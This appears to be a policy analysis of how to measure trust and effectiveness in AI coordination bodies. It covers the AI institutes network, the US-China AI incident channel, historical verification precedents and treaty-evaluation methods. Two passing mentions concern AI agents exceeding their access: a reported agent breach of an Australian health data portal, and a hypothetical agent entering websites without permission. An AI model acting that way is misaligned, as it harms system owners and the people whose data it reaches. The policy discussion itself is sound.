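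A crisis channel also needs someone willing to answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) cites the Chinese balloon incident of February 2023, when China did not answer a US call on an existing crisis line. Zhao, the specialist interviewed in the paper, said that China prefers private, bilateral contact when it is seriously worried about escalation, and uses multilateral meetings for publicity. If so, a large body might give China and others a common vocabulary, but they are unlikely to turn to it in an emergency.

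### How meetings might build trust

The political scientist Andrew Kydd treats trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), he argues that two sides can cooperate once this belief is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on what each side could gain or lose.

Suppose an institute is deciding whether to share a secret test method with a partner. It gains £100,000 if the partner protects the method and loses £400,000 if the partner misuses it. Sharing makes sense only if the institute is more than 80% sure that the partner will protect the method, so at 60% it should not share.

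Kydd's answer to this problem is the *costly signal*, an act that reassures because an untrustworthy party would be unwilling to do it. Suppose a trustworthy partner would let the institute inspect all its code and logs 90% of the time, and an untrustworthy one only 20% of the time. If the partner allows the inspection, the probability that it is trustworthy rises from 60% to (0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 87%, and the institute can share. A friendly speech would leave the probability at 60%, because both kinds of partner can give one. A lavish reception would also leave it at 60%, because it is expensive but costs both kinds the same.

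Kydd applied this to the end of the Cold War. In December 1988, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without waiting for the West to do the same. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have been reluctant to give up those troops.

Repeated meetings can have a similar effect through much smaller acts, since each meeting is a chance to check whether a partner did what it promised at the last one. If a reliable partner keeps 95% of its promises and an unreliable one keeps 70%, five kept promises in a row also raise the probability that a partner is reliable from 60% to 87%. One broken promise then lowers it to 54%. This is a reason to end each meeting with small tasks that others can check.

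Meeting in person may also help people judge each other's intentions. Holmes (2013), in *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, drew on neuroscience to argue that people can read intentions from expressions and tone of voice, which a letter does not convey. But people are not very good at spotting deception. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled experiments with more than 24,000 people and found that they correctly told lies from truth 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For example, Neville Chamberlain came back from meeting Hitler in September 1938 believing that he could rely on Hitler's word.

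Most of those experiments used strangers and low stakes, so officials who meet for years may do better. Even so, an evaluator should treat warm feelings after a meeting only as evidence that people got on, and use other evidence to judge whether their trust is justified.

### Trust may come before cooperation

It's also possible that governments cooperate because they already trust each other, and that the meetings add little. Australia, Canada, the UK and the US had shared intelligence for decades before they joined the Network. A survey that found high trust among them today would mostly be measuring trust they had before joining.

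Cooperation may also need less trust than people assume, if both sides are frightened enough. American and Chinese leaders first discussed a channel for AI emergencies in Woodside, California, in 2023. Four people who attended the stalled 2024 Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the discussion to export controls (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, thought China saw any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

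The two governments did agree that November to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons, and Sullivan thought this showed they could achieve something together. The incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing, but it returned to the idea of a channel in May 2026 because the abilities of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, alarmed officials in both capitals. The danger had changed, but eighteen months without much contact had presumably not built trust.

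The earlier talks may have made the 2026 negotiations easier, so the history does not prove that they were useless. But an evaluator who found only that trust and cooperation were both high could not tell which came first. Checking the dates helps, as does comparing attendees with colleagues in the same institute who did not attend.

### Seismologists who began before there was a treaty

The closest precedent for joint AI testing is probably the Group of Scientific Experts, which worked in Geneva from 1976 to 1996. Sweden proposed it to the disarmament conference there. Governments had argued since the 1950s about whether they could detect secret underground nuclear tests, and the group's job was to work out how countries could pool their earthquake recordings to do so. It had no mandate to negotiate a ban.

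The experts ran three large trials. In the first, in 1984, 37 countries exchanged basic measurements, such as when a tremor arrived and how strong it was, over a network that weather services already used. In 1991 they exchanged full recordings, and four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington, analysed them separately. The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre near Washington. By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996. They built much of the experts' design into the treaty's monitoring system, which includes 170 seismic stations.

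The trials clearly produced common data formats and procedures, and gave the countries good reason to trust each other's technical work. Because of the trials, scientists who had known one another for years were also available when negotiations began. That probably saved time, since negotiators finished the text in only about two and a half years.

It is much harder to show that the trials improved trust in intentions. The move from basic measurements to full recordings came after Gorbachev took power, stopped Soviet nuclear testing for 18 months and let American scientists put seismometers near the Soviet test site. Political change may therefore explain the deeper cooperation, in line with the objection. France and China were still testing weapons in 1996. In 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, partly because opponents doubted that anyone could verify it. The treaty is still not in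 force.

Much of the detailed history also comes from participants, including Dahlman, Ringdal and colleagues (2020) in *The Inside Story of the Group of Scientific Experts*. They know what happened in the meetings, but they are not the best judges of whether states would have agreed on a treaty without them.

AI institutes can copy the format of these trials, but they lack several advantages that the seismologists had. Earthquakes let the seismologists practice every day, and an explosion sends out waves that other countries can record even if the government responsible objects. A dangerous AI system may produce no sign outside the company that runs it. Methods for testing AI can also be out of date within a year, whereas the physics of explosions stayed the same for 20 years. The Soviet Union was in the group from early on, but China is not in the Network.

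### Practising on a fake warhead

In 2007, the UK and Norway started working on a problem closer to the one posed by secret AI models, with the British non-profit VERTIC as an independent observer. If a country with nuclear weapons promises to dismantle a warhead, inspectors from a country without them need to confirm that it has done so, but must not learn how to build one.

In June 2009 Britain and Norway held an exercise in Norway with their roles reversed. Norwegians played "Torland", which had a warhead to dismantle, and British specialists played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the weapon. In December 2010 Norwegians inspected a British site. The two countries also built an *information barrier*, a device that measures radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or red light.

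The host worried that the device might record secrets, and the inspectors worried that the host had rigged it to show green. Designing it together let each side look for what it feared.

The exercises showed that the two sides could work on the problem without sharing weapons secrets, and revealed practical difficulties that a paper plan would have missed. They can't show much about trust between rivals, because Britain and Norway are NATO allies, there was no real warhead, and no disarmament treaty followed. An inspector in an exercise also has less reason to be suspicious than one whose country's safety depends on the result.

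A good procedure can reduce how much trust the parties need, which is the more useful lesson for AI. In the earlier example, the institute had to be 80% sure of its partner because it could lose £400,000. If it ran its secret test inside a sealed system that releases only the result, and this cut the possible loss to £100,000, it would need to be only 50% sure. An evaluator who measured only whether trust rose would miss that gain.

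### Asking people

A survey is the cheapest way to measure trust. The evaluator asks the same staff the same questions before the body starts work and every year afterwards. *Measuring Trust* (Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues, 2000) found that general questions measure trust poorly.

The experimenters asked Harvard students standard survey questions, such as whether one can trust most people, and later had many of them play a game in pairs. One player received $15 and could send any part of it to the other. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the second player decided how much to return. Students who said they trusted people did not send noticeably more money, but they tended to return more, so their answers were a better guide to their own trustworthiness than to their trust in others. Questions about past behaviour, such as how often students lent things to friends, predicted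 trusting behaviour better.

A survey for an AI institute should therefore ask what people have done. "In the past year, did you use one of the Korean institute's results without repeating the test?" is a more useful question than "Do you trust the Korean institute?" The students played for small sums and did not answer to a government, so the finding may not apply exactly to officials, but there is no obvious reason why officials' general statements would be more reliable than the students'.

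The small number of respondents is another weakness. If four people from each of ten institutes respond, a rise from 50% to 65% is a difference of six people, which a few new employees could cause. Staff may also give flattering answers if they think the secretariat will read them.

Researchers have had the same difficulties with unofficial dialogues, in which academics, retired officials and others from rival countries talk without representing their governments. *Talking to the Enemy* (Kaye, 2007) examines such dialogues in the Middle East and South Asia and separates three steps: changing the participants' views, spreading those views to a wider group, and influencing policy. The dialogues did best at the first step and had much less success with the third. Participants in a coordination body are closer to policy because they are already officials, but a test engineer who now trusts a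 foreign colleague still may not be able to change a minister's decisions.

In *Long-Term Effects of Peace Workshops in Protracted Conflicts*, Malhotra and Liyanage (2005) measured behaviour as well as stated attitudes among young Sri Lankans a year after a four-day workshop that mixed ethnic groups. Participants expressed more empathy for the other groups than comparable people who had not attended, and gave more of their own money to help poor children from those groups. One comparison group was especially useful because organisers had nominated its members for the workshop but lacked the budget to bring them.

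An AI institute could create a similar comparison by nominating 12 people for eight places on a staff exchange and drawing lots. It would need to run several exchanges to have enough people for a meaningful comparison. We also can't infer from an effect on young people's generosity whether officials would share secrets.

### Mapping contacts

A contact map records who communicates with whom. Before the work starts, the evaluator asks each person to name everyone they contacted at other institutes about testing in the past three months, then repeats the question a year later. A link counts only if both people name each other.

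Suppose 12 of the invented network's 45 pairs of institutes (27%) have at least one link at the start, and 27 (60%) do a year later. The evaluator should then remove the best-connected person from the data and count again. If the count falls from 27 pairs to 15, most of the gain depends on one official and could be lost if that official takes another job.

An evaluator can use email records instead of people's memories, as long as they collect only names and dates and leave out messages about hotels and agendas. But both methods measure contact, which doesn't always reflect trust, since two institutes may write to each other constantly because they can't agree.

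### Watching what members do

Behaviour is better evidence than opinions or contacts, because members risk something when they act on trust. Three kinds are fairly easy to record.

The simplest measure is how quickly institutes reply to each other. Each institute logs when it sent a technical request and when it got a useful answer, not just an acknowledgement. Replies may slow because a partner is short of staff or a request is hard, so the log should note how difficult each request was.

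The sensitivity of what members share is a closer measure of trust in intentions. An evaluator could score shared material from 0 to 4, with 0 for published material, 1 for unpublished methods, 2 for raw logs, 3 for ways around a model's safeguards and 4 for results on unreleased models. A rise from mostly 0s to mostly 2s would be significant. But a low score may only reflect secrecy laws or a contract with a company, so members should record why they refused a request.

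An evaluator can measure an institute's confidence in a partner's competence by counting how often it relies on the partner's test results without rerunning the tests. A higher count is good only if the results are sound, and an overworked institute might accept everything. To check for this, a referee could plant errors in four of 20 practice reports, with everyone's agreement beforehand. Ideally, the institute would accept the 16 sound reports and query the other four.

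### Crisis exercises

An exercise can test whether a channel works before anyone needs it. The referee sends an invented warning at an unannounced time within an agreed fortnight, then records how long it takes for someone to acknowledge it, for it to reach a person with authority to act, and for the recipient to explain correctly what happened. People may respond faster because they know an exercise is due. A surprise message between rivals could cause the alarm it is meant to prevent, so the first few exercises should have a fixed date.

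The same exercise can test whether two governments share a vocabulary. Each government reads short descriptions of 20 past incidents and separately decides which ones deserve a warning. If they agree on 14, their agreement rate is 70%, but they would agree on about half if each tossed a coin. A common correction divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which gives (0.70 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, where 1 is perfect agreement. The governments can then discuss the six cases on which they differ at their next meeting.

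### What the Network's records show

The Network's members have published enough to judge some of these gains roughly. Contacts seem to have grown. Staff from nine members worked on the multilingual and agent exercises, and Singapore and South Korea went on to do a study of their own. The names in the reports could be used to draw a partial map of contacts, but it would be biased, since people who wrote a report together were bound to be in touch. The eight practices agreed in San Diego are evidence of a shared vocabulary.

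There is less evidence that members trust each other with sensitive material. Anyone could download most of the models in the joint tests, and most of the tests were public. France did let the UK run an internal benchmark, which is a modest sign of trust. It would be a stronger sign if the Canadian institute were willing to send other members details of ways around a model's safeguards, but so far this is a recommendation, and nobody outside knows whether it has sent any.

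The dispute in autumn 2026 over the UK's access to new American models is a reason not to expect too much from trust between technical staff. The US and UK institutes had worked together for longer than almost any other pair, but whatever trust existed between their staff evidently did not settle a political decision.

There appears to be no public survey of the members' staff, no record of reply times and no crisis exercise. The institutes could still recover a baseline for contacts using email records from before the first meeting in November 2024. It's too late to do the same for opinions, since people cannot reliably remember how much they trusted someone two years ago.

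### The US–China incident channel

The US and China are at an earlier stage, so an evaluator could still measure almost everything from the start. Their economic negotiators met in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead a new AI dialogue and had already held its first session. Two days later the White House announced the dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported. China's account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), described both similarly.

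The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Beijing replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and it still says "artificial intelligence". This difference is probably harmless, but the lack of a public definition of "incident" matters much more. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report published days after the summit, noted that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would disclose.

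Specialists quoted in *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US government broadcaster Voice of America, suggested different thresholds for a warning. The consultant Paul Triolo gave the example of an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. An OpenAI agent recently breached an Australian government health data portal, and the company reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. A similar breach at a Chinese ministry would warrant a warning under Triolo's threshold but might not under Chan's.

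Triolo also pointed out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, since it cannot share information it does not have. The channel would need technical staff as well, and whether it lasted would depend on how both sides protected sensitive information.

The governments had made little of this public by late November. In a 10 November speech carried by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected to exchange practices for testing models before release, and described the channel as a way to alert each other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen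 on 19 November, Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks, but the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the channel. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the dialogue's next session would be on 27 November.

Bessent later said that the leaders had also agreed in Shenzhen to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An unwritten promise is easy to make and hard to check, so by Kydd's reasoning it should do little to reassure either side.

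The same applies to the friendliness of the meeting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described hand-holding and a brief hug, while CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) noted that the US had just introduced new curbs on AI chips. A government would send a more convincing signal by reporting an embarrassing incident at one of its own companies before the other side found out.

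In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on long-running talks between the US and Chinese militaries about safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Whether a session goes ahead during a quarrel is therefore a better measure of the AI dialogue than whether it goes ahead now.

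A channel for emergencies may also go unused for years, which could mean either that nothing happened or that nobody trusted it. To address this, logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* suggests keeping the channel in practice with regular non-emergency exchanges. Swaine (2024), in *Avoiding the Abyss*, counts nine major political and military crises between the two countries since 1949 and proposes a joint working group and a crisis manual that both countries accept in advance.

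The baseline for the channel is no public staff, threshold or procedure, and no known alerts. An evaluator with access to either government could record the share of monthly test messages that get a reply within an hour, and how often the two sides agree on the 20 past incidents. Outsiders could list the serious incidents that reach the news and ask officials whether a warning arrived first. They may not get an answer, because both governments have reasons to keep alerts secret.

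### A small measurement plan

Mengesha proposes judging coordination bodies in general by whether they measurably improve coordination over the status quo, rather than by whether they guarantee it. This requires a record of the status quo. The table gives a plan for the invented ten-member network, and all its figures are assumptions. The members would agree on the targets before seeing any results.

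| Gain | Measure | Baseline | Target after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in intentions | Requests for unpublished material that partners grant | 5 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Confidence in competence | Sound practice reports accepted without a repeat test | 6 of 16 | 12 of 16 |
| Confidence in competence | Planted errors caught | 3 of 4 | At least 3 of 4 |
| Personal contacts | Pairs of institutes with a working link | 12 of 45 | 22 of 45 |
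| Personal contacts | Typical wait for a useful reply | 6 working days | 3 working days |
| Shared vocabulary | Past incidents on which members agree | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Crisis channel | Time for a warning to reach someone with authority | 30 hours | 8 hours |

A yearly survey would mainly help explain these measures. If replies got slower but staff reported more trust, for example, the slowdown might be due to a staff shortage.

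The plan would take 62.5 working days and cost about $57,000 at the ledger's daily rate, or 1.2% of what the network costs. Forty staff would each spend half an hour on the survey and contact map, 10 liaison officers would each spend a day on the request log, and 20 people would each spend a day on the exercise and practice reports. An analyst would work the remaining 30 days.

The analyst should not work for the secretariat, which has an interest in good results. The analyst should also publish only figures combined across institutes, because an institute that expects its own refusals to be published may stop recording them.

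## Finding out what the body caused

If the invented network met every target in its measurement plan, its members would know that they were replying faster and sharing more, but not whether the network was the reason. They might be replying faster because two institutes hired more staff, and sharing more because a new AI model alarmed them all.

### Why a change can follow a body without coming from it

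Governments often join bodies that recommend what they already plan to do. A government that had decided in 2024 to pay for careful testing was more likely to join the Network and also more likely to test carefully afterwards. Because of this *selection bias*, comparing that government with one that had no such plans would make the Network look effective even if the Network had no effect.

People who study treaties have disagreed about the same problem. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accepted a warning from the political scientist Jana von Stein that selection bias can distort estimates of what treaties do. But they argued that a treaty can attract governments that would have complied anyway and still change what governments do once they have joined. Similarly, even if the keenest governments joined the Network, membership could still have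 changed what they did. To find out, an evaluator has to estimate what those governments would have done without it.

Other bodies may recommend the same change. An institute that starts checking its AI graders against human judgements could have got the idea from the Network, NIST, the EU's code of practice or a mistake of its own. Since the same experts work with several of these bodies, even the institute's staff may not remember where they first heard the idea.

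The small number of cases makes the body's effects harder to identify. There is only one network of AI institutes, so a statistician can't compare networks that met often with those that rarely met. Its ten members all joined in the same year, which also rules out comparing early joiners with late ones.

### A score for what a body achieved

Helm and Sprinz (2000), in *Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, proposed a score that makes the estimate of life without the body explicit. Researchers now call it the Oslo-Potsdam measure:

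*effectiveness = (actual result − result without the body) ÷ (best achievable result − result without the body)*

The numerator is the improvement the body brought about, and the denominator is the most it could have brought about. A body that changed nothing scores 0, and one that achieved everything possible scores 1.

Suppose the invented network wants any two institutes that run the same test to get the same result. They now do so for 55% of tests. An evaluator estimates that the share would have been 40% without the network and that the best achievable share is 90%, because some models change or disappear before a second institute can test them. The score is (55 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40) = 0.30. If the evaluator had instead estimated that the share would have been 50% without the network, the score would be (55 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.125. Raising that one estimate by ten points cuts the score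 by more than half.

The estimate of the best achievable share matters too, as this table of scores for the same 55% shows.

| Share without the network | Best achievable share: 90% | Best achievable share: 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The evaluator also has to choose which result to measure. Helm and Sprinz recommended a result between a body's rules, which governments may ignore, and its final effect on the world, which may take decades to appear. For air pollution, they chose cuts in emissions. For AI institutes, reproducible test results are a similar compromise, because they are closer to safety than a published guide and much easier to observe than prevented accidents.

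Helm and Sprinz applied the measure to European agreements on air pollution, including the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur. Across 25 countries, sulphur emissions fell by 49% between 1980 and 1993. Helm and Sprinz estimated that they would have fallen by 41% without international cooperation and by 62% with perfect cooperation. They therefore credited cooperation with only about eight of the 49 percentage points. The published score for sulphur is 0.39, close to what these rounded figures give. For nitrogen oxides, another cause of acid rain, the score was 0.31.

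Nobody could observe a Europe without these agreements, so country teams interviewed experts in ten countries. Each team spoke to at least one person from government, one from an environmental group and one from a university. A specialist with long experience of the agreements also answered the same questions for every country. Where answers differed, Helm and Sprinz averaged them. The nitrogen estimates came from that specialist alone, and Helm and Sprinz advised treating them with more caution.

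The best achievable cuts came from a model. It treated the experts' estimates as what each government would do if it cared only about damage inside its own borders, which indicated how much each government valued clean air. The model then calculated the best cuts if every government also counted the damage to its neighbours. A mistake in the experts' estimates therefore affects both ends of the scale.

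Helm and Sprinz rejected the easier method of treating the protocol's own target, a 30% cut, as the best achievable result, because governments tend to promise what they already expect to deliver. Under that method, an AI network that promised one joint test a year and held it would get a perfect score, however little the test achieved.

The score is least reliable where there was little room for improvement. Experts estimated that Switzerland would have cut its sulphur emissions by 55% anyway, and the best cut according to the model was 56%. One more percentage point of actual reduction would have changed the Swiss score by 0.92. The UK had far more room, from 29% to 71%, so one point would have changed its score by only 0.02. The same problem could arise for AI institutes if testing software improves so quickly that nearly everyone's results become reproducible without any network.

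### Is a faulty score better than none?

Oran Young, a leading scholar of international environmental agreements, reviewed this and other approaches in *Inferences and Indices* (2001). He doubted that experts could reliably estimate what would have happened without an agreement. He also thought the underlying theory assumed too little cooperation in that case, which would exaggerate the agreement's effect. People disagree about what the best result is. The score also omits what governments have learned but not yet acted on, and it omits side effects, so an agreement that does more harm than good could still score well.

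Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) replied in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness* that the experts knew how much countries had cooperated before the agreements, so their estimates did not assume that cooperation started from nothing. They accepted that no model includes every cause, but noted that Young had not offered a better one. They also argued that a biased score can still be useful for comparisons. If two scores for the same body contain roughly the same error, the evaluator can tell whether the body is improving.

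Young (2003), in *Determining Regime Effectiveness*, praised the concept but found that the new version still had no sound way to estimate either the result without the agreement or the best possible result. He rejected the argument that a faulty measure is better than none. The measure had also not been compared with methods that trace an agreement's effects without giving it a score.

In their rejoinder, *Regime Effectiveness and the Oslo-Potsdam Solution*, Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003) called their measure imperfect but not fundamentally flawed. They agreed that the alternatives were useful, but most of these show only whether an agreement made a difference, not how much of the problem remains. Without a common scale, it is also hard to compare agreements.

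For AI bodies, it is risky to assume that errors cancel out, because testing methods change so fast. Suppose that over a year the share of reproducible results rises from 55% to 60%, while the share the institutes would have reached without the network rises from 40% to 50%. The true score falls from 0.30 to 0.25. An evaluator who still uses last year's 40% would report a rise to 0.40 and wrongly conclude that the network was becoming more effective.

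Young's point about learning is also a serious problem for the Network, since many of its gains may be contacts and shared vocabulary that have not yet changed any test. The score is still worth calculating, because the evaluator has to write down two estimates that a report could otherwise leave vague. Hovi and colleagues suggested using the whole spread of expert answers instead of their average. If one expert thinks the institutes would have reached 30% alone and another thinks 50%, the scores are 0.42 and 0.125, and the report should include both.

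### What studies of treaties suggest

An evaluator can start with evidence on how often similar arrangements have worked. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) conducted the largest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. They searched 24,096 records, found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, and combined 199 estimates from the 82 studies that could be analyzed together.

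Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. The review found no measurable benefit overall from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a summary for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reported that in these five fields, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from the treaty's institutions, was the only design choice that might improve results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference.

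The summary also reports weaker effects for treaties negotiated by more countries, perhaps because governments made the text less demanding until everyone could accept it. Treaties from economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. The difference might only reflect the subjects covered, since economic organisations negotiate more trade and finance treaties.

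The Network cannot punish anyone, but that is less of a problem than it first seems, because enforcement matters most where a member can gain by breaking its promise. Poirier and Hoffman explain some of the worst results this way, since a repressive government may sign a human rights treaty for the diplomatic credit and carry on as before. An AI institute that secretly ignored an agreed test method would mainly make its own results harder to compare. Enforcement would matter more if the Network tried to stop members from approving dangerous models to help their own companies.

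The outcomes also differ, because many of the treaty studies looked at distant results, such as rates of child labour, while the Network's first aim is to change how a few hundred people test models. That change is easier to achieve, but it is worth less if it never leads to safer AI.

Even for treaties, the review does not prove that most failed. Governments have made more than 250,000 treaties, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many of them rigorously enough to detect a benefit. To combine different outcomes, the reviewers converted each result into a *Z-statistic*, which measures how clearly an effect stands out from chance. A small, well-documented effect can have a higher Z-statistic than a large, poorly documented one, so readers can learn little from the review about how much good a treaty did.

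Studies found larger effects when governments signed a treaty than when it later became law, and Poirier and Hoffman suggest that the negotiations themselves may influence governments. If so, a voluntary network could achieve something through its meetings alone. But selection bias would produce the same pattern, because a government may sign once it has decided to act.

The Network could try mild pressure, such as publishing a list of which members follow its guidance. The protocol for the review, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, listed "naming and shaming" and fines as examples of enforcement. But the review only weakly supports publishing such a list, because transparency alone made no detectable difference to treaties.

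The World Health Organization's code on recruiting health workers from abroad is a closer comparison than most treaties, because it is voluntary. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* describes interviews in four high-income countries, 11 months and then four years after governments adopted the code. Both times, most interviewees reported no significant change in policy as a direct result. The Network has an easier task, because the code asks wealthy countries to limit recruitment that may help their own hospitals. The findings are still a reason to assume that a voluntary guide probably changed little, unless good evidence shows otherwise.

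### Testing one claim about the Network's guide

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed a guide that recommends setting aside a group of test questions that nobody may look at while improving the test. Suppose a member institute started doing this in October 2026. Did the guide cause the change?

*Contribution analysis* starts by writing down, step by step, how the guide could have had this effect. Here, the steps are that someone at the institute read the guide or a draft and realised that the old procedure was weaker, a manager approved a new one, and testers followed it. The evaluator then looks for evidence of each step and for other explanations of the change. If the written procedure changed but the October test logs look like those from June, the guide changed the document but not the testing.

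Contribution analysis usually shows whether the guide was one of the causes. It rarely shows that the guide was the only cause, and it would be strange to expect that when the guide itself draws on earlier work.

*Process tracing* is a way of judging the evidence for each step. The evaluator asks how likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true, and how likely it would be if the claim were false.

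Some evidence must exist if the guide caused the change:

- Staff had the guide or a draft before they decided to change the procedure.
- The old procedure did not already include the practice.
- Test logs from after the change show that testers followed it.

If any of this is missing, the claim fails. Evaluators call these requirements *hoop tests*. Passing them is only weak support for the claim, since an institute that copied NIST in October would pass them too. The dates also need careful interpretation, because members helped write the guide and staff may have seen a draft long before July.

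Other evidence would be surprising if the guide had not caused the change:

- A request to change the procedure gives the guide as the reason.
- Minutes show that staff rejected the same practice when another agency proposed it and accepted it after the Network's members had agreed on it.
- The new procedure copies an unusual detail that appears in the guide and nowhere else.

This is *smoking-gun* evidence. Finding it strongly supports the claim, but not finding it proves little, because people often change how they work without recording why.

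Wording can help identify where an institute got an idea. The Network's guide uses the term "capability elicitation" for adjusting prompts and settings to bring out what a model can do, while NIST's draft calls this "performance optimisation". An institute that uses "capability elicitation" probably did not copy directly from NIST. But the UK's institute also uses that term, so the wording cannot show whether the idea came from the Network's guide or from the UK.

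The evaluator then looks for signs of each rival explanation.

| Rival explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The institute had already planned the change | A work plan or budget from before the first draft includes it |
| The institute followed NIST or the UK | Staff notes refer to those documents, or the change came before the Network's draft |
| The EU's code prompted it | A legal memo recommends the change to meet the code |
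| A failed test prompted it | An incident report from just before the change describes leaked questions |
| A new employee brought the practice along | It appears first in that person's tests |
| The institute gave the idea to the Network | Early drafts credit the institute with that passage |

The last of these would reverse the claim, because the institute would have changed the guide. This is a particular risk with the UK's institute, whose earlier protocol recommended the practice. Some rival explanations can be true alongside the claim. If staff ignored NIST's draft until colleagues explained it at a Network meeting, both NIST and the Network contributed.

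Probabilities can make the reasoning easier to check. Suppose the evaluator starts with a 30% chance that the guide was a cause. If it was, staff certainly had a draft before the change. If it wasn't, there is still a 60% chance that they had one. Finding the draft in their files raises the probability that the guide was a cause to 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), or 42%. Suppose also that a written request citing the guide is 50% likely if the guide was a cause and 5% likely if it wasn't. Finding the request raises the probability from 42% to 88%, while searching properly and not finding one lowers it from 42% to 27%.

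All these figures are assumptions, and another evaluator might choose different ones. Helm and Sprinz similarly complained that process tracing depends heavily on the judgement of whoever does it. As one safeguard, two evaluators can write down their probabilities separately before opening the files. In interviews, they should ask staff why the procedure changed before mentioning the Network, because staff may otherwise give the answer they think the evaluator wants.

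A convincing case at one institute does not mean that the guide influenced the other nine. The evaluator should choose a few institutes at random, including some that kept their old procedures. If the secretariat chooses them, it will probably pick its successes.

### Comparisons that could help

Case studies show how a change happened, and comparisons help estimate how large the effect was. The evaluator can compare members with non-members, the same institute at different times, or subjects the guidance covers with subjects it leaves out.

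An evaluator can compare the Network's members with similar non-members. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul statement but never joined, though they are imperfect comparisons because both belong to the EU, which is a member. Anyone can also read the Network's guidance, and if some non-members have copied it, the comparison will understate the Network's effect. Members may have been keener on testing from the start, which would make the comparison overstate the effect. The evaluator can reduce this selection bias by choosing non-members that had similar budgets and had published similar tests before May 2024, though there may be very few of them.

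In groups this small, a difference could also be due to chance. Suppose six of ten members have adopted a practice, compared with three of ten similar non-members. Even if membership made no difference, a gap at least this large in the members' favour would occur about 18% of the time.

Comparing an institute's tests from before and after it joined the Network avoids the differences between countries, but it can't separate the Network's effect from that of everything else that happened in the meantime. It also requires tests from before the institute joined, and most members have hardly any, because even the oldest institutes were only about a year old when the Network first met.

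*Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* used a better version of this design, an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forward and compares it with what happened. This works well for cigarette consumption, which countries have recorded for decades, but two test reports are not enough to establish a trend. The publication of the guide in July 2026 is a more promising event to study than joining the Network, because some institutes had been publishing tests for about two years by then. The result could still be misleading if NIST finished its own guidance or a regulator introduced new rules around the same time.

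The tobacco study also separated the effect of adopting a treaty from the effect of the policies the treaty recommended. An evaluator of the Network needs to make the same distinction. Reserving unseen questions may improve every test that uses them, but the Network deserves credit only if it leads more testers to reserve them.

The July guide covers automated tests but not tests of agents, so an evaluator could score both kinds of test from the same institutes on the same practices, such as reporting uncertainty and keeping full logs. The figures below are invented.

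| Type of test | Practices followed before the guide | Practices followed a year later | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests, which the guide covers | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Agent tests, which it leaves out | 35% | 47% | 12 points |

Both kinds of test improved, so 12 of the 20 points probably came from something other than the guide, such as better staff or software. The remaining eight are an estimate of the guide's effect. Because the same institutes ran both kinds of test, differences in budgets and enthusiasm between countries do not affect the estimate.

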